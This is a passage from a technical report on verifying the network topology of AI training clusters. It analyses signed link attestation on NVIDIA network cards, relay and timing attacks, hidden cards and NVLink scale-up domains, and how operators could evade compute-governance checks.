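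This works well against the selective relay. Suppose the card sends all its data through a MACsec channel whose key exists only in the card and in leaf switch 4. A relay can still divert the encrypted frames to another switch, but that switch cannot decrypt them or send back frames that the card will accept. To keep the link useful, the relay has to pass everything on to leaf switch 4, so it does little more than lengthen the cable.

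This works only under three conditions. First, the key must stay inside the two attested devices. Administrators often set up MACsec with a key they enter on both sides, and an operator who knows that key can give it to a third device. Second, the card must reject unencrypted frames, and its attestation must cover that setting. Third, the switch must be sound, because MACsec ends at leaf switch 4, which decrypts the frames and may forward them to any other port.

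MACsec, 802.1X and LLDP are all Ethernet standards. An InfiniBand cluster would need an equivalent that ties the accelerators' data to an authenticated neighbour, and signing the discovery replies would not be enough.

### Signatures at both ends

If the switch can also attest, the verifier can ask for matching statements from both ends of each cable. It could do this in four steps.

1. The verifier sends the same random number to card A and leaf switch 4.
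2. The card sends a message down the cable with this number, its own identity and port, and a second random number that it has just generated. The switch does the same in the other direction.
3. Each device signs a record of what it sent and what it received, with the port on which each message left or arrived.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the two records agree.

The messages would fit in LLDP, which lets organisations define their own fields of up to about 500 bytes. A signature on the P-384 curve, which BlueField-3 uses, takes 96 bytes. Certificates are longer, so the devices could send them to the verifier separately.

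With signatures from both the card and the switch, the verifier could detect a card that names the wrong neighbour, as long as the switch is sound, because the two records would not match. The procedure also shows that the information is recent, since the verifier's random number has now crossed the cable. However, the verifier must also attest the switches. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches already measure their start-up software into a TPM, but they would still need a program to write these records and a protected key to sign them.

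A relay can pass both messages along unchanged, and the records will still agree. The devices could partly address this by including the signed records in the MACsec key agreement. The verifier would then know that the channel carrying the data ends at the same two devices that signed, but not how long the cable is or whether other equipment sits between them.

### Timing

Relays add delay, and no relay can send a signal faster than light. In optical fibre, light takes about 5 nanoseconds (ns) per metre. An extra 100 metres adds 500 ns in each direction, or 1 microsecond (µs) to a round trip.

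To measure a round trip, the card records when it sends a message (*t₁*) and when the reply arrives (*t₄*). The neighbour records when it receives the message (*t₂*) and when it sends the reply (*t₃*). The time spent on the cable is

*(t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)*

Each subtraction uses only one device's clock, so the clocks need not agree on the time of day. They must run at nearly the same rate, but ordinary hardware is accurate enough. A clock that is off by 100 parts per million mismeasures a 10 µs interval by only 1 ns, or 10 centimetres of fibre. A one-way measurement is much harder, because a 1 µs disagreement between the two clocks would add an error equivalent to 200 metres of cable.

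| Effect on the round trip | Time | Equivalent length of extra fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m of extra fibre | 1 µs | 100 m |
| One extra switch, assuming 500 ns in each direction | 1 µs | 100 m |
| Clock rate wrong by 100 parts per million over 10 µs | 1 ns | 0.1 m |
| Software timestamps that vary by 10 µs | 10 µs | 1,000 m |

Data-centre switches typically take from a few hundred nanoseconds to about a microsecond to pass on a frame, and longer when other traffic is waiting. An ordinary switch used as a relay should therefore be detectable on a short cable, as long as the devices record times in hardware, because software timestamps vary too much. Creating a signature is far too slow to include in the measurement, so the devices should exchange random numbers first and sign the record of the times afterwards.

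Published tests of timing are much coarser than this. Skowyra and colleagues showed that two compromised computers could relay discovery frames over a wireless connection without setting off TopoGuard, the defence that Hong and colleagues had built. They then added a latency check, which raises an alarm when a link's delay exceeds the upper quartile of recent delays plus three times the interquartile range. In their emulated network, each link took 5 milliseconds and the attackers' private channel took 10. In the alarm they report, a false link had a delay of 22 milliseconds, and the threshold was 14.

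A signal takes five milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre. The experiment shows that the principle works, but a verifier in a data hall would need to detect a difference several thousand times smaller. Skowyra and colleagues also exclude relays made from specialised forwarding hardware, which a prover could buy. *Real-time Link Verification in Software-Defined Networks* (Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues, 2023) describes a latency attack that gets past both TopoGuard and the version with the timing check.

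Timing gives only an upper limit on the cable's length. If the declared cable is 10 metres long and the verifier accepts anything up to 30 metres, it won't notice a relay that adds less than 200 ns to the round trip. An optical circuit switch, which steers light from one fibre to another with tiny mirrors, adds little delay beyond that of the fibre inside it. The verifier also has to trust the neighbour's timestamps, because it subtracts the neighbour's processing time from the round trip. If the neighbour overstates that time by 1 µs, the cable appears 100 metres shorter than it is.

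### A map of 32 links

Suppose four servers have eight scale-out cards each, and every link has passed these checks. Card 1 of every server connects to leaf switch 1, card 2 to leaf switch 2, and so on. Each card uses its port as a single 800 Gb/s link, so the verifier receives signed statements for 32 links. It draws these links as the edges of a graph whose 12 nodes are the four servers and eight switches. NVIDIA's topology files already have a suitable format. In the sample file, one line links port P2 of a switch to a named card port in a named server.

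The graph shows that all four servers share all eight switches. GPU 3 in one server can reach GPU 3 in any other through leaf switch 3, if the switch's settings allow traffic between those ports. GPU 3 can also reach GPU 5 in another server by sending its data over NVLink to GPU 5 in its own server, which forwards it through leaf switch 5. The 32 GPUs can therefore work as one cluster, even without spine switches. Each server can send up to 6.4 Tb/s over its eight links. If the prover had declared four isolated servers, the graph would be strong evidence against that declaration.

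It is much weaker evidence that the cluster contains *only* 32 GPUs. Adding a second group of four servers with its own eight leaf switches gives the verifier 64 edges in two separate halves. A single cable between leaf switch 1 and leaf switch 9 would join the halves into a cluster of 64 GPUs, but the cards' 64 statements would stay the same because no card is connected to that cable.

Other servers may also use the same switches. If each leaf switch has 64 ports, the four declared servers use four ports on each and leave 60 free. Sixty more servers could each connect one card to every leaf switch. That would add 480 GPUs, and all 32 original edges would still be correct.

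The graph also omits any link that has no witness at either end. A server's ordinary Ethernet port for host management could connect to another hall, and so could a card that the prover left off the list.

### Proving that no other link exists

One valid statement can prove that a link exists, but to prove that there are no other links, the verifier needs a complete list of ports and an explanation for each. If the switches can attest, the verifier could build such a list as follows.

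1. Start with the declared cards and switches.
2. Obtain from each switch a signed list of all its ports, including the unused ones.
3. For every port with a live link, obtain a matching statement from the device at the other end.
4. Add any new device to the list, and repeat until no new devices appear.

In the four-server example, the eight leaf switches have 512 ports. The known cards account for 32. Each of the remaining 480 must either have no live link or connect to another attested device, whose ports the verifier then checks the same way. This check would reveal the sixty extra servers and the cable to the second group.

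A missing reply does not prove that nothing is connected. NVIDIA's *Connected Host Metadata*, which covers a tool that identifies what is attached to a switch, explains that a switch with no traffic and with LLDP disabled has nothing to report. The UFM tool's "unknown neighbour" error may mean that a device is undeclared or that LLDP is off. An operator looking for cabling mistakes can treat a missing reply as a nuisance, but a verifier has to count a live port without a matching statement as an unexplained link and send an inspector if no explanation arrives.

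The procedure finds only devices that connect, directly or through others, to those on the initial list. If the prover has used undeclared cards and switches to build a second network in the same servers, and that network never connects to a declared switch, every port on the list will be accounted for. Only inspecting the servers could then show that the list was incomplete.

A signed list describes the ports at only one moment, so it can miss a link that is up at other times. If a forbidden link is up for a fraction *f* of the time and the verifier checks at *n* random moments, the chance that all *n* checks miss it is *(1 − f)ⁿ*. For a link that is up 10% of the time, 30 checks would all miss it about 4% of the time. This assumes that the prover cannot react to a check, but the prover usually sees the request arrive, and an optical circuit switch can change a connection in a fraction of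 a second.

A continuous record would be better. The card and the switch could each log every loss of link and every change of neighbour, and sign the log together with the current state. A counter in the card's TPM that can only go up would prevent the operator from erasing entries by restarting the card. A relay might hold the card's link up while it swaps the device behind it, so the log should also include every new MACsec key agreement. The replacement device would lack the old key and have to negotiate a new one.

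## Which cards carry the traffic between accelerators

The third premise, that all the accelerators' outside traffic passes through attested cards, can hold only if the cards that sign statements are on the data's path. In NVIDIA's reference designs for current servers, the one card that can run a link agent serves the front-end network, while other cards carry most of the data between accelerators. The newest design, the Vera Rubin rack, gives that card control over the others but doesn't route their data through it.

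### Three server designs

NVIDIA's rack-scale systems separate scale-out and front-end cards as the B300 server does. They divide 72 GPUs among 18 four-GPU servers called *compute trays*. According to NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, each tray in the GB300 NVL72 rack has four ConnectX-8 SuperNICs and one BlueField-3, and the two kinds of card connect to separate sets of switches. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* says that training across several trays uses the SuperNICs' network, while traffic with storage, management systems and the internet uses BlueField's.

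For the successor, NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 ConnectX-9 SuperNICs and 18 BlueField-4 DPUs per rack. That is eight SuperNICs per tray, or two per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* confirms the per-tray count.

| | HGX B300 server | GB300 NVL72 tray | Vera Rubin NVL72 tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Scale-out cards | 8 ConnectX-8 | 4 ConnectX-8 | 8 ConnectX-9 |
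| Scale-out bandwidth | 6.4 Tb/s | 3.2 Tb/s | 6.4 Tb/s |
| Front-end card | 1 BlueField-3 | 1 BlueField-3 | 1 BlueField-4 |
| Front-end ports | 2 × 400 Gb/s | 2 × 400 Gb/s | 2 × 400 Gb/s |

BlueField's ports account for at most a fifth of the bandwidth in the GB300 tray and a ninth in the other two.

The BlueField-3 cards still matter to a verifier. An operator might declare groups of 128 accelerators, or 16 B300 servers, with no fast link between groups. Scher and Thiergart's example of a training run would need about 131 GB/s out of each group. Even if each BlueField-3 moved only 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, the sixteen in a group would together move 800 GB/s, about six times what the training run needs. The front-end network normally joins all the servers in a hall, so a cap on bandwidth between groups has to limit that network too. Attachment statements from the BlueField cards would help check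 this part of the declaration, but they would not cover the eight scale-out cables on each server.

Some servers use BlueField cards for both jobs, such as Cisco's H200 server with nine BlueField-3 cards. The eight that serve as SuperNICs have Arm cores, but according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* they default to NIC mode, in which the cores are inactive and the card works like a ConnectX. NVIDIA has added a measurement for attestation in this mode, so a verifier may be able to check the firmware, but inactive cores can't run a link agent. The operator could switch all eight cards to DPU mode, but would then have eight more Linux systems to run and secure. NVIDIA argues against giving every network card its own processor. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, which sells the alternative, said at the Hot Chips chip design conference that this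 would use four times as much power as a single BlueField-4.

### Data that bypasses the Arm cores

Accelerators in different servers usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data from one machine's memory to another's without either main processor handling it.

1. Software on both hosts tells the cards which regions of GPU memory they may read and write, and sets up a connection between the cards.
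2. To send gradients, the software puts a short request in a queue. The request gives the address of the data, its length and its destination in the other server.
3. The sending card reads the data from GPU memory over PCIe, divides it into packets and sends them.
4. The receiving card writes the data into the other GPU's memory and acknowledges it.

The card's hardware does steps 3 and 4, even on a BlueField card in DPU mode. Software on the card's Arm cores decides how to treat a connection and loads the matching rules into the hardware, which applies them to the packets. So although NVIDIA describes all of the host's traffic in this mode as flowing through a virtual switch's "control plane" on the Arm cores, the cores do not handle every packet. NVIDIA lists RDMA among the tasks of BlueField-4's inline engines. The cores could not handle a whole tray's traffic anyway, because a Vera Rubin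 tray sends up to 900 GB/s (7.2 Tb/s), over three times the 275 GB/s that ServeTheHome gives for BlueField-4's memory bandwidth.

To make an attachment statement, the card needs the neighbour's LLDP frames, not this data. A hardware rule can send those frames to the Arm cores while RDMA packets bypass the cores. The cores can also read from hardware registers whether the port is up, its speed and how many bytes it has sent. LLDP frames and RDMA packets share one cable, so knowing where the frames come from also shows where the packets go, unless the prover has installed a selective relay.

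Operators already collect this information on the card. Version 2.1 of NVIDIA's Infra Controller, the open-source program that manages BlueField cards, gathers LLDP data on the DPU to identify the switch ports its cables connect to. In one of its two configurations, it also checks that the stored data is fresh. A link agent could reuse much of this code and add the verifier's random number and a signature. But it would cover only BlueField's own ports, not the SuperNICs'.

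### BlueField Astra

Astra, short for Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture, extends BlueField's control to the SuperNICs. NVIDIA announced it at CES in January 2026 as part of the Vera Rubin NVL72 tray. It is for cloud companies that rent out *bare-metal* servers, where the tenant gets the whole machine, including the host's operating system. These companies already control the front-end network through BlueField, but before Astra, software on the host configured the scale-out cards, so a tenant could interfere with them.

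NVIDIA gives each ConnectX-9 in the tray a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4. ServeTheHome infers from a talk and a demonstration that these connections use PCIe.

1. The company sends this policy to the BlueField-4 through its out-of-band port, a management port that NVIDIA's datasheet rates at 1 Gb/s and that is separate from the front-end ports.
2. Software on BlueField's Arm cores turns the policy into rules for each SuperNIC. For the scale-out network, this software is a version of Open vSwitch, a widely used open-source virtual switch.
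3. BlueField loads the rules into each ConnectX-9 over its dedicated connection.
4. Each ConnectX-9 applies the rules in hardware to the packets that pass through it, and BlueField collects data on the results.

The tenant can still use the SuperNICs to move data between GPUs, but the host's operating system has no access to their management functions.

NVIDIA claims that with Astra "the DPU controls all network I/O to and from the compute node". This is a fair description if "controls" means setting the rules, but not all the traffic passes through the DPU. NVIDIA counts 7.2 Tb/s per tray, with 800 Gb/s through BlueField-4 and 1.6 Tb/s on each of four scale-out paths, and explains that not all the scale-out traffic goes through BlueField's interface. The Hot Chips talk described the DPU as owning the data path, which is easier to misread as meaning that all traffic passes through it. ServeTheHome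 points out that the management links let NVIDIA avoid putting a BlueField-4 on every ConnectX-9 link.

"All" is also too strong, because NVLink carries data in and out of the tray without passing through a network card. The 7.2 Tb/s also excludes management ports, such as the one on the DGX version's baseboard management controller and BlueField's own out-of-band port. Even BlueField's port, at 1 Gb/s, has over nine times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth training run would need. Moving GPU data out that way would take special software, but the prover can write it. A network card added to the tray will have no dedicated connection to BlueField, so Astra will have no control over it.

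Control of the SuperNICs may be enough for a verifier. A link agent on the BlueField-4 would only need each SuperNIC to report which device is at the other end of the cable, which doesn't require the agent to handle the SuperNICs' data.

### Whether Astra is available and what it reports

Mynavi News' *NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始。AIエージェントでBlackwell GB200比最大4.8倍のスループット* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave began offering Vera Rubin NVL72 racks on 30 September and that a first customer is already using them in production. NVIDIA describes the system as in full production.

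It is harder to tell whether these racks run Astra. At Hot Chips, ServeTheHome saw a live demonstration in which a BlueField-4 displayed all the ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin system and the traffic crossing them. But NVIDIA's datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms and, as with attestation, refers readers to the release notes of DOCA, BlueField's software kit, for availability. NVIDIA's list of new features for the July release has sections for BlueField-3 and BlueField-2 but does not mention Astra. NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* (2026), for the October release, mentions BlueField-4 only to rule out support for one programming language, though that page covers only compatibility. NVIDIA may be supplying the software directly to large cloud companies. Until NVIDIA documents a public release, a verifier should not assume that a given Vera Rubin rack runs Astra.

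NVIDIA's descriptions of Astra mention monitoring and telemetry, but not identifying the device at the far end of a SuperNIC's cable. Adding this on Ethernet seems to require only a small change, since the rules that BlueField loads into a ConnectX-9 could include one that sends BlueField a copy of each LLDP frame. On InfiniBand, BlueField would have to send a discovery query out of the SuperNIC's port and read the reply.

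The descriptions don't cover attestation of the SuperNICs either. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that ConnectX-9 can attest its own firmware, so a verifier could check each card separately, but that would not show which BlueField-4 each SuperNIC is connected to. BlueField-3's management controller is not a model for this, because both of its attestation targets are on its own card.

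A link agent on the BlueField-4 could fill the gap by forwarding the verifier's random number to the eight SuperNICs over their dedicated connections, collecting their signed replies and including them in its own signed statement. The agent could not forge the replies, because it doesn't have the SuperNICs' keys. The verifier would still have to trust the agent's claim that the replies came over those connections, and trust that it copied the neighbour data correctly.

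### Tying a card to a server

A card's certificates identify the card but not the server it is in, which operators also need to know. NVIDIA's *Redfish Workflow* describes how the Infra Controller matches each card to its server.

1. The management controller on each BlueField card reports the card's serial number.
2. The server's baseboard management controller lists the devices on the server's PCIe bus, with their serial numbers.
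3. If the same number appears in both places, the Infra Controller records that the card is in that server.
4. If the PCIe list contains no BlueField card, the software tries a list of network adapters. As a last resort, it uses a list that the operator has typed in.

The method helps an operator avoid mistakes, but it gives a verifier little assurance. The description doesn't mention a signature on the serial numbers, and step 4 lets the operator assign a card to a server by hand. The software compares the number of cards it finds only with the number the host reports, so it won't notice if the host leaves out a card. It pairs only BlueField cards that aren't in NIC mode, so it covers none of the scale-out cards in the designs above.

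NVIDIA also supplies a simulator that generates such inventories without any hardware. It comes with version 2.1 of the Infra Controller and imitates the management controllers of servers and DPUs so that developers can test the software. In one run it simulated 4,500 servers with two DPUs each, and the Infra Controller took them through its normal procedures. A dishonest operator could imitate one server in the same way.

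Signatures could strengthen the link between a card and the GPUs in its server. Since July 2026, BlueField-3's firmware has let the host request attestation over PCIe, the bus that joins the card to the rest of the server. A small program on the host could send the verifier's random number to the device in each PCIe slot, and the server's TPM could sign the replies together with the slot numbers. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs also have attestation keys, so the same program could query them. The verifier would then have a signed list of the cards and GPUs on one server's bus, along with the bus's layout, showing which card is closest to each GPU.

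This works only if the verifier can attest the program on the host. An altered program could forward the random number to a genuine card elsewhere, like the one in the storeroom, and report that the reply came from slot 3. Signing takes far longer than the extra trip, so the delay would be hard to notice.

A verifier can also start from *platform certificates*, a scheme from the industry body Trusted Computing Group. The server's manufacturer signs a list of the parts it installed and ties the list to the server's TPM. The verifier can compare this list with the devices detected on the bus, without having been at the factory. The list goes out of date as soon as a technician replaces a failed card. If the operator issues the updated certificate, the verifier has to trust the operator about the new part.

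### Moved cards and undeclared cards

Suppose the operator moves a declared SuperNIC from server 12 to a cheap server with no GPUs and leaves it cabled to leaf switch 4. An undeclared card replaces it in server 12 and connects the GPU to a different network. The declared card still passes attestation, and its attachment statement is still true, but the verifier's map now shows a GPU server on leaf switch 4 where there is none.

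A check over PCIe would detect that someone had moved the card away from the GPUs, because they would no longer respond on the same bus. A card normally loses power when someone removes it, so the verifier could use a signed count of restarts to tell when to repeat the check. Routine maintenance also causes restarts, and the verifier would have to repeat the check after those too.

Moving a card is probably harder in a Vera Rubin tray because NVIDIA designs the BlueField-4 into the tray instead of adding it as an optional card. The operator could still swap the whole tray.

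An undeclared card is harder to find, because the verifier has no certificate for it and never sends it a request. A signed list of everything on the PCIe bus would reveal a card that was plugged in at the time. It would miss a card that the operator adds afterwards, and it would also miss one hidden by altering the host's start-up firmware unless the verifier attests that firmware too. The Infra Controller's alarms are of limited use. It raises an alert when a server has fewer GPUs than expected, which helps an operator notice missing parts but doesn't help the verifier find an extra card. It can also report that someone has opened a server's case, but this information comes from the logs of a management controller that the operator runs.

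Physical inspection is the most direct remedy. An inspector can open the server, count the cards, account for every PCIe slot and connector, and seal the case. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the verifier has reason to believe the cards have not been changed. The operator would have to call the inspector back for each repair, which could happen often in a hall with thousands of cards.

### Nine cards in one server

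Suppose the operator declares a B300 server with nine network cards. The server also has a 10 Gb/s Ethernet port for host management, like the one on the DGX B300. The operator has secretly put a tenth card, a 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7, into a free PCIe slot. The verifier has built a link agent for BlueField-3 and requests all available evidence from every declared card.

| Connection | Declared? | Proves its firmware? | Signs an attachment statement? | Bandwidth |
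|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ConnectX-8 SuperNICs | Yes | Yes | No | 6.4 Tb/s |
| 1 BlueField-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the link agent | 0.8 Tb/s |
| Host management port | No | No | No | 10 Gb/s |
| 1 ConnectX-7 | No | It could, but the verifier doesn't know to ask | No | 400 Gb/s |

All nine declared cards provide proof of their firmware, so the operator can truthfully report that it has attested all of them. Only one of the nine, with 11% of the declared bandwidth, can show where its cable goes. The other eight, which are on the main path between GPUs in different servers, provide no evidence about their wiring. The tenth card runs at 400 Gbit/s, 16 times the draft treaty's limit of 25 Gbit/s, but it doesn't change any result of the check.

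In a Vera Rubin tray with Astra, one link agent on the BlueField-4 might cover all nine declared cards and the full 7.2 Tb/s if NVIDIA gave it the neighbour data. That check, too, would miss an undeclared tenth card.

For B300 servers already in use, signed statements from the leaf switches may provide evidence about the eight scale-out cables more quickly, but those statements would depend on unsigned LLDP frames from the servers.

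## Accelerator links that pass through no network card

Scale-up links such as NVLink bypass the network cards, with or without BlueField Astra, so they would have no witness even if every card in a cluster could sign an attachment statement. The third premise therefore fails for scale-up traffic. How much that matters depends on how many accelerators these links join and how much training an operator can do over the links alone.

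### What the links carry

A model too large for one GPU's memory has to be split across several. In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's parameters. Each GPU computes a partial result from its slice, and the GPUs must add these results together before starting the next layer. Tensor-parallel GPUs exchange data several times per layer, more often than data-parallel groups, which average their gradients once per batch.

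Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). At two bytes per number, each token takes 32,768 bytes. During training, GPUs usually combine partial results four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back. They therefore combine 126 × 4 × 32,768 bytes, or about 16.5 MB, for each token, and about 34 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

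NVLink ports are on the GPU. Data leaves one GPU through these ports, crosses an NVSwitch chip and enters another GPU's memory. It never crosses PCIe, so a network card can't count the bytes or detect the link.

Other companies' accelerators also have links that, like NVLink, bypass the network cards. Google's TPUs connect directly to neighbouring TPUs over the inter-chip interconnect, and AWS connects its Trainium chips with NeuronLink.

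### How many accelerators they join

A *scale-up domain* is a set of accelerators that can all reach each other over these links. NVIDIA lists domains of 8 GPUs for fourth-generation NVLink, and of 8 or 72 for the fifth and sixth generations. The 72-GPU domains are the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA also sells a smaller product, the Vera Rubin NVL4, which joins four GPUs.

AWS's domains are similar in size, with 64 Trainium2 chips in one "UltraServer" and up to 144 chips in the Trainium3 version. Google's are much larger. The research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) says that a TPU pod can exceed 9,000 accelerators before any traffic has to use the scale-out network. It also predicts that NVIDIA's domains will grow from 72 GPUs now to 576.

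### Bandwidth per accelerator

Manufacturers quote network speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s) for one direction, but NVLink speeds in gigabytes or terabytes per second for both directions combined. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture*, for example, gives fifth-generation NVLink as 1.8 TB/s "bidirectional" per GPU. A byte is eight bits, so comparing them means dividing the network speed by eight and the NVLink speed by two.

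For one GPU in a GB300 rack, the calculation is:

- Scale-out: 800 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 100 GB/s in each direction
- NVLink: 1,800 GB/s ÷ 2 = 900 GB/s in each direction

| Per GPU | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink, each direction | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| Scale-out cards | 1 × 800 Gb/s | 2 × 800 Gb/s |
| Scale-out, each direction | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
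| NVLink relative to scale-out | 9 times | 7.5 times |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's current specifications. At launch, NVIDIA gave a preliminary figure of 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, which would make the ratio 9 again. The specifications also list 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU counting both directions, or 225 GB/s each way. That matches the 200 GB/s of two SuperNICs plus a quarter of the 100 GB/s that the tray's BlueField-4 provides.

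Bandwidth units are easy to confuse. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists the scale-out bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s, but NVIDIA gives 1.6 Tb/s per GPU. The misprint makes the cards look eight times as fast as they are, and slightly faster than NVLink in one direction.

Moving the 34 GB from the tensor-parallel example takes about 0.04 seconds at 900 GB/s and 0.34 seconds at 100 GB/s. At the slower speed, the GPUs spend much of that time waiting. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain and use the network cards for traffic that tolerates more delay, such as gradients.

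### A rack of 18 trays

The operator of a Vera Rubin rack might declare that it works as 18 separate servers, one per tray, with four GPUs each. This could be true, because NVLink's management software can divide a rack into partitions so that GPUs in different partitions cannot reach each other over NVLink. The verifier wants to know whether the operator has divided the rack this way.

Assume that NVIDIA has built everything the verifier could ask of the network cards. Each tray has eight SuperNICs, each using its port as a single link, and a BlueField-4 with two more links. The rack's 18 trays therefore produce 18 × 10 = 180 attachment statements, all true and correctly signed.

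Each statement names a port on a card and a port on an Ethernet or InfiniBand switch. The operator can change the NVLink partitions without changing any of these ports. It can divide the trays into equal groups of 4, 8, 12, 24, 36 or 72 GPUs, and the 180 statements are identical in all six cases.

The statements should therefore not change the verifier's opinion about the NVLink groups at all. If it thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that NVLink joined all 72 GPUs, it should still think so after checking every signature:

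*P(statements | one group of 72) = P(statements | 18 groups of 4)*

The statements still show which trays the scale-out network joins, as in the earlier example with 32 links.

The error is worst when the scale-out network is missing. An operator might leave all 144 SuperNICs unplugged and declare that the rack is only for inference. The verifier's map would show 18 four-GPU servers with only front-end links, although NVLink might join them into one machine. Each server could send the others 6 TB/s over NVLink, more than six times what its ten network links could carry together.

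### How much training fits in one rack

A single rack has enough memory to train a large model. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser, which stores a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages of past gradients. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 TB, plus working space for intermediate results. The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have 20.7 TB.

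The main limit is time. NVIDIA rates the rack at 288 PFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,260 for 8-bit and 2,520 for training in its 4-bit format, where one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a run achieves 40% of the rated speed, then

*training time = total operations ÷ (0.4 × rated speed)*

| Total operations | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 days | 23 days | 11 days |
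| 10²⁵ (threshold in the EU AI Act) | 2.8 years | 230 days | 115 days |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 10 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 10²⁶ (threshold in a former US order) | 28 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the two legal thresholds and the size of the Llama run. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The US threshold came from a 2023 executive order that the government revoked in 2025. The 8-bit and 4-bit columns are optimistic because training usually keeps some calculations in more precise formats, which run more slowly.

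Whether the gap matters depends on the rule the verifier is checking. An operator can exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month on a single rack, without sending any traffic between GPUs through the network cards. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same rack could pass 10²⁵ in about eight months. A single rack is too slow to be of much use for reaching 10²⁶.

An operator who wants to repeat the Llama run within 90 days needs about 10 racks with 8-bit arithmetic, or 43 with 16-bit, and those racks have to exchange gradients. Some newer models don't fit in one rack. NVIDIA's example for Vera Rubin is a model with 10 trillion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would take up 160 TB, the GPU memory of about eight racks.

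Traffic between racks has to pass through network cards, but these need not be fast or known to the verifier. In Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth example, each group of 128 accelerators needed 13.1 MB/s. A Vera Rubin rack using 8-bit arithmetic is about ten times as fast as 128 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. If it handled the same share of each batch, it would finish in about a tenth of the time and so need about ten times the bandwidth. That is about 131 MB/s, or 1 Gb/s, which is well within the capacity of a 10 Gb/s management port.

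A TPU pod, by contrast, could finish the Llama run in months. At 40% of their rated speed, 16,384 H100s would take about 68 days, so a pod of 9,000 chips no faster than an H100 would take about four months, and recent TPUs are faster. nacicankaya likewise concludes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside a pod, unseen by a witness that observes only the scale-out network. NVIDIA's hardware may also make this possible. A domain of 576 GPUs as fast as today's could finish the Llama run in under four months with 8-bit arithmetic.

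### Observing the links from outside

Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult for a verifier to observe NVLink with a network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing over a link. Installing one would mean replacing or modifying components that carry terabytes per second, and NVLink is proprietary. They consider links between servers easier to tap, because these carry nearer 100 GB/s, follow more open specifications and use parts that are easier to swap. However, a tap there reveals less about what the accelerators are doing.

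The cables inside a rack are also hard to tap. A passive splitter can divert some of the light from an optical fibre, but NVLink in the 72-GPU racks runs over high-speed copper, which can't be split this way. According to nacicankaya, a tap on copper has to decode the electrical signal and send it on again, which adds about 60 nanoseconds or more at each hop. The alternative is an NVSwitch chip that copies a sample of its traffic to a monitoring port, but only NVIDIA could make one. In nacicankaya's estimate, either approach would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

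Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At that scale, a run on NVIDIA hardware has to extend beyond one rack, so links that bypass network cards cannot hide the whole run. They can still hide much of what the run computes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check more than the cluster's size.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a developer to prove that its training run followed a declared procedure. They propose two kinds of network witness, a tap that belongs to the auditor and an attested smart NIC, but say that neither can observe NVLink traffic. If a run uses data parallelism between servers and tensor parallelism inside them, only the traffic between servers has an independent witness. They list verifying the traffic inside servers as an open problem. One solution would be for the GPU to hash its own NVLink traffic in a protected mode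 and sign the result, but they say that NVIDIA's current protected mode has neither the interface nor the speed for this.

Their protocol also treats NVLink as traffic inside a server. This fits the eight-GPU servers of the H100 generation, where 16,384 GPUs form 2,048 NVLink domains with network cards between them. In 72-GPU racks, the same number of GPUs would form only 228 domains. Traffic that used to cross a network card could then stay on NVLink, so the same witness would observe less traffic on newer hardware.

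### Evidence from GPUs and NVLink switches

The devices at the ends of the links could provide the missing evidence. NVIDIA already has a tool that checks how these devices connect in servers with eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and four NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the tool's steps, summarized below.

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is set up for confidential computing, a mode that protects a tenant's data.
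2. It obtains signed evidence from every GPU and checks it, either locally or through NVIDIA's attestation service.
3. It does the same for every switch.
4. It checks the topology, meaning that the devices connect in the expected configuration.

The sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows eight GPUs, four switches and a successful topology check. This is closer to what an outside verifier needs than anything a network card can offer, but NVIDIA made the tool for tenants who want to know that the links are secure. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* requires that the server's eight GPUs and four switches all belong to a single tenant, and that the user has full administrator rights on the host. An outside verifier cannot rely on the printed result, because a dishonest prover could print the same text.

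The verifier would have to check the signed evidence on its own computer. This seems possible, because the tool can load evidence from a file, if the devices sign a random number that the verifier chose. The signed reports would also have to identify the device at the other end of each link, because the prover can change that information if software on the host supplies it.

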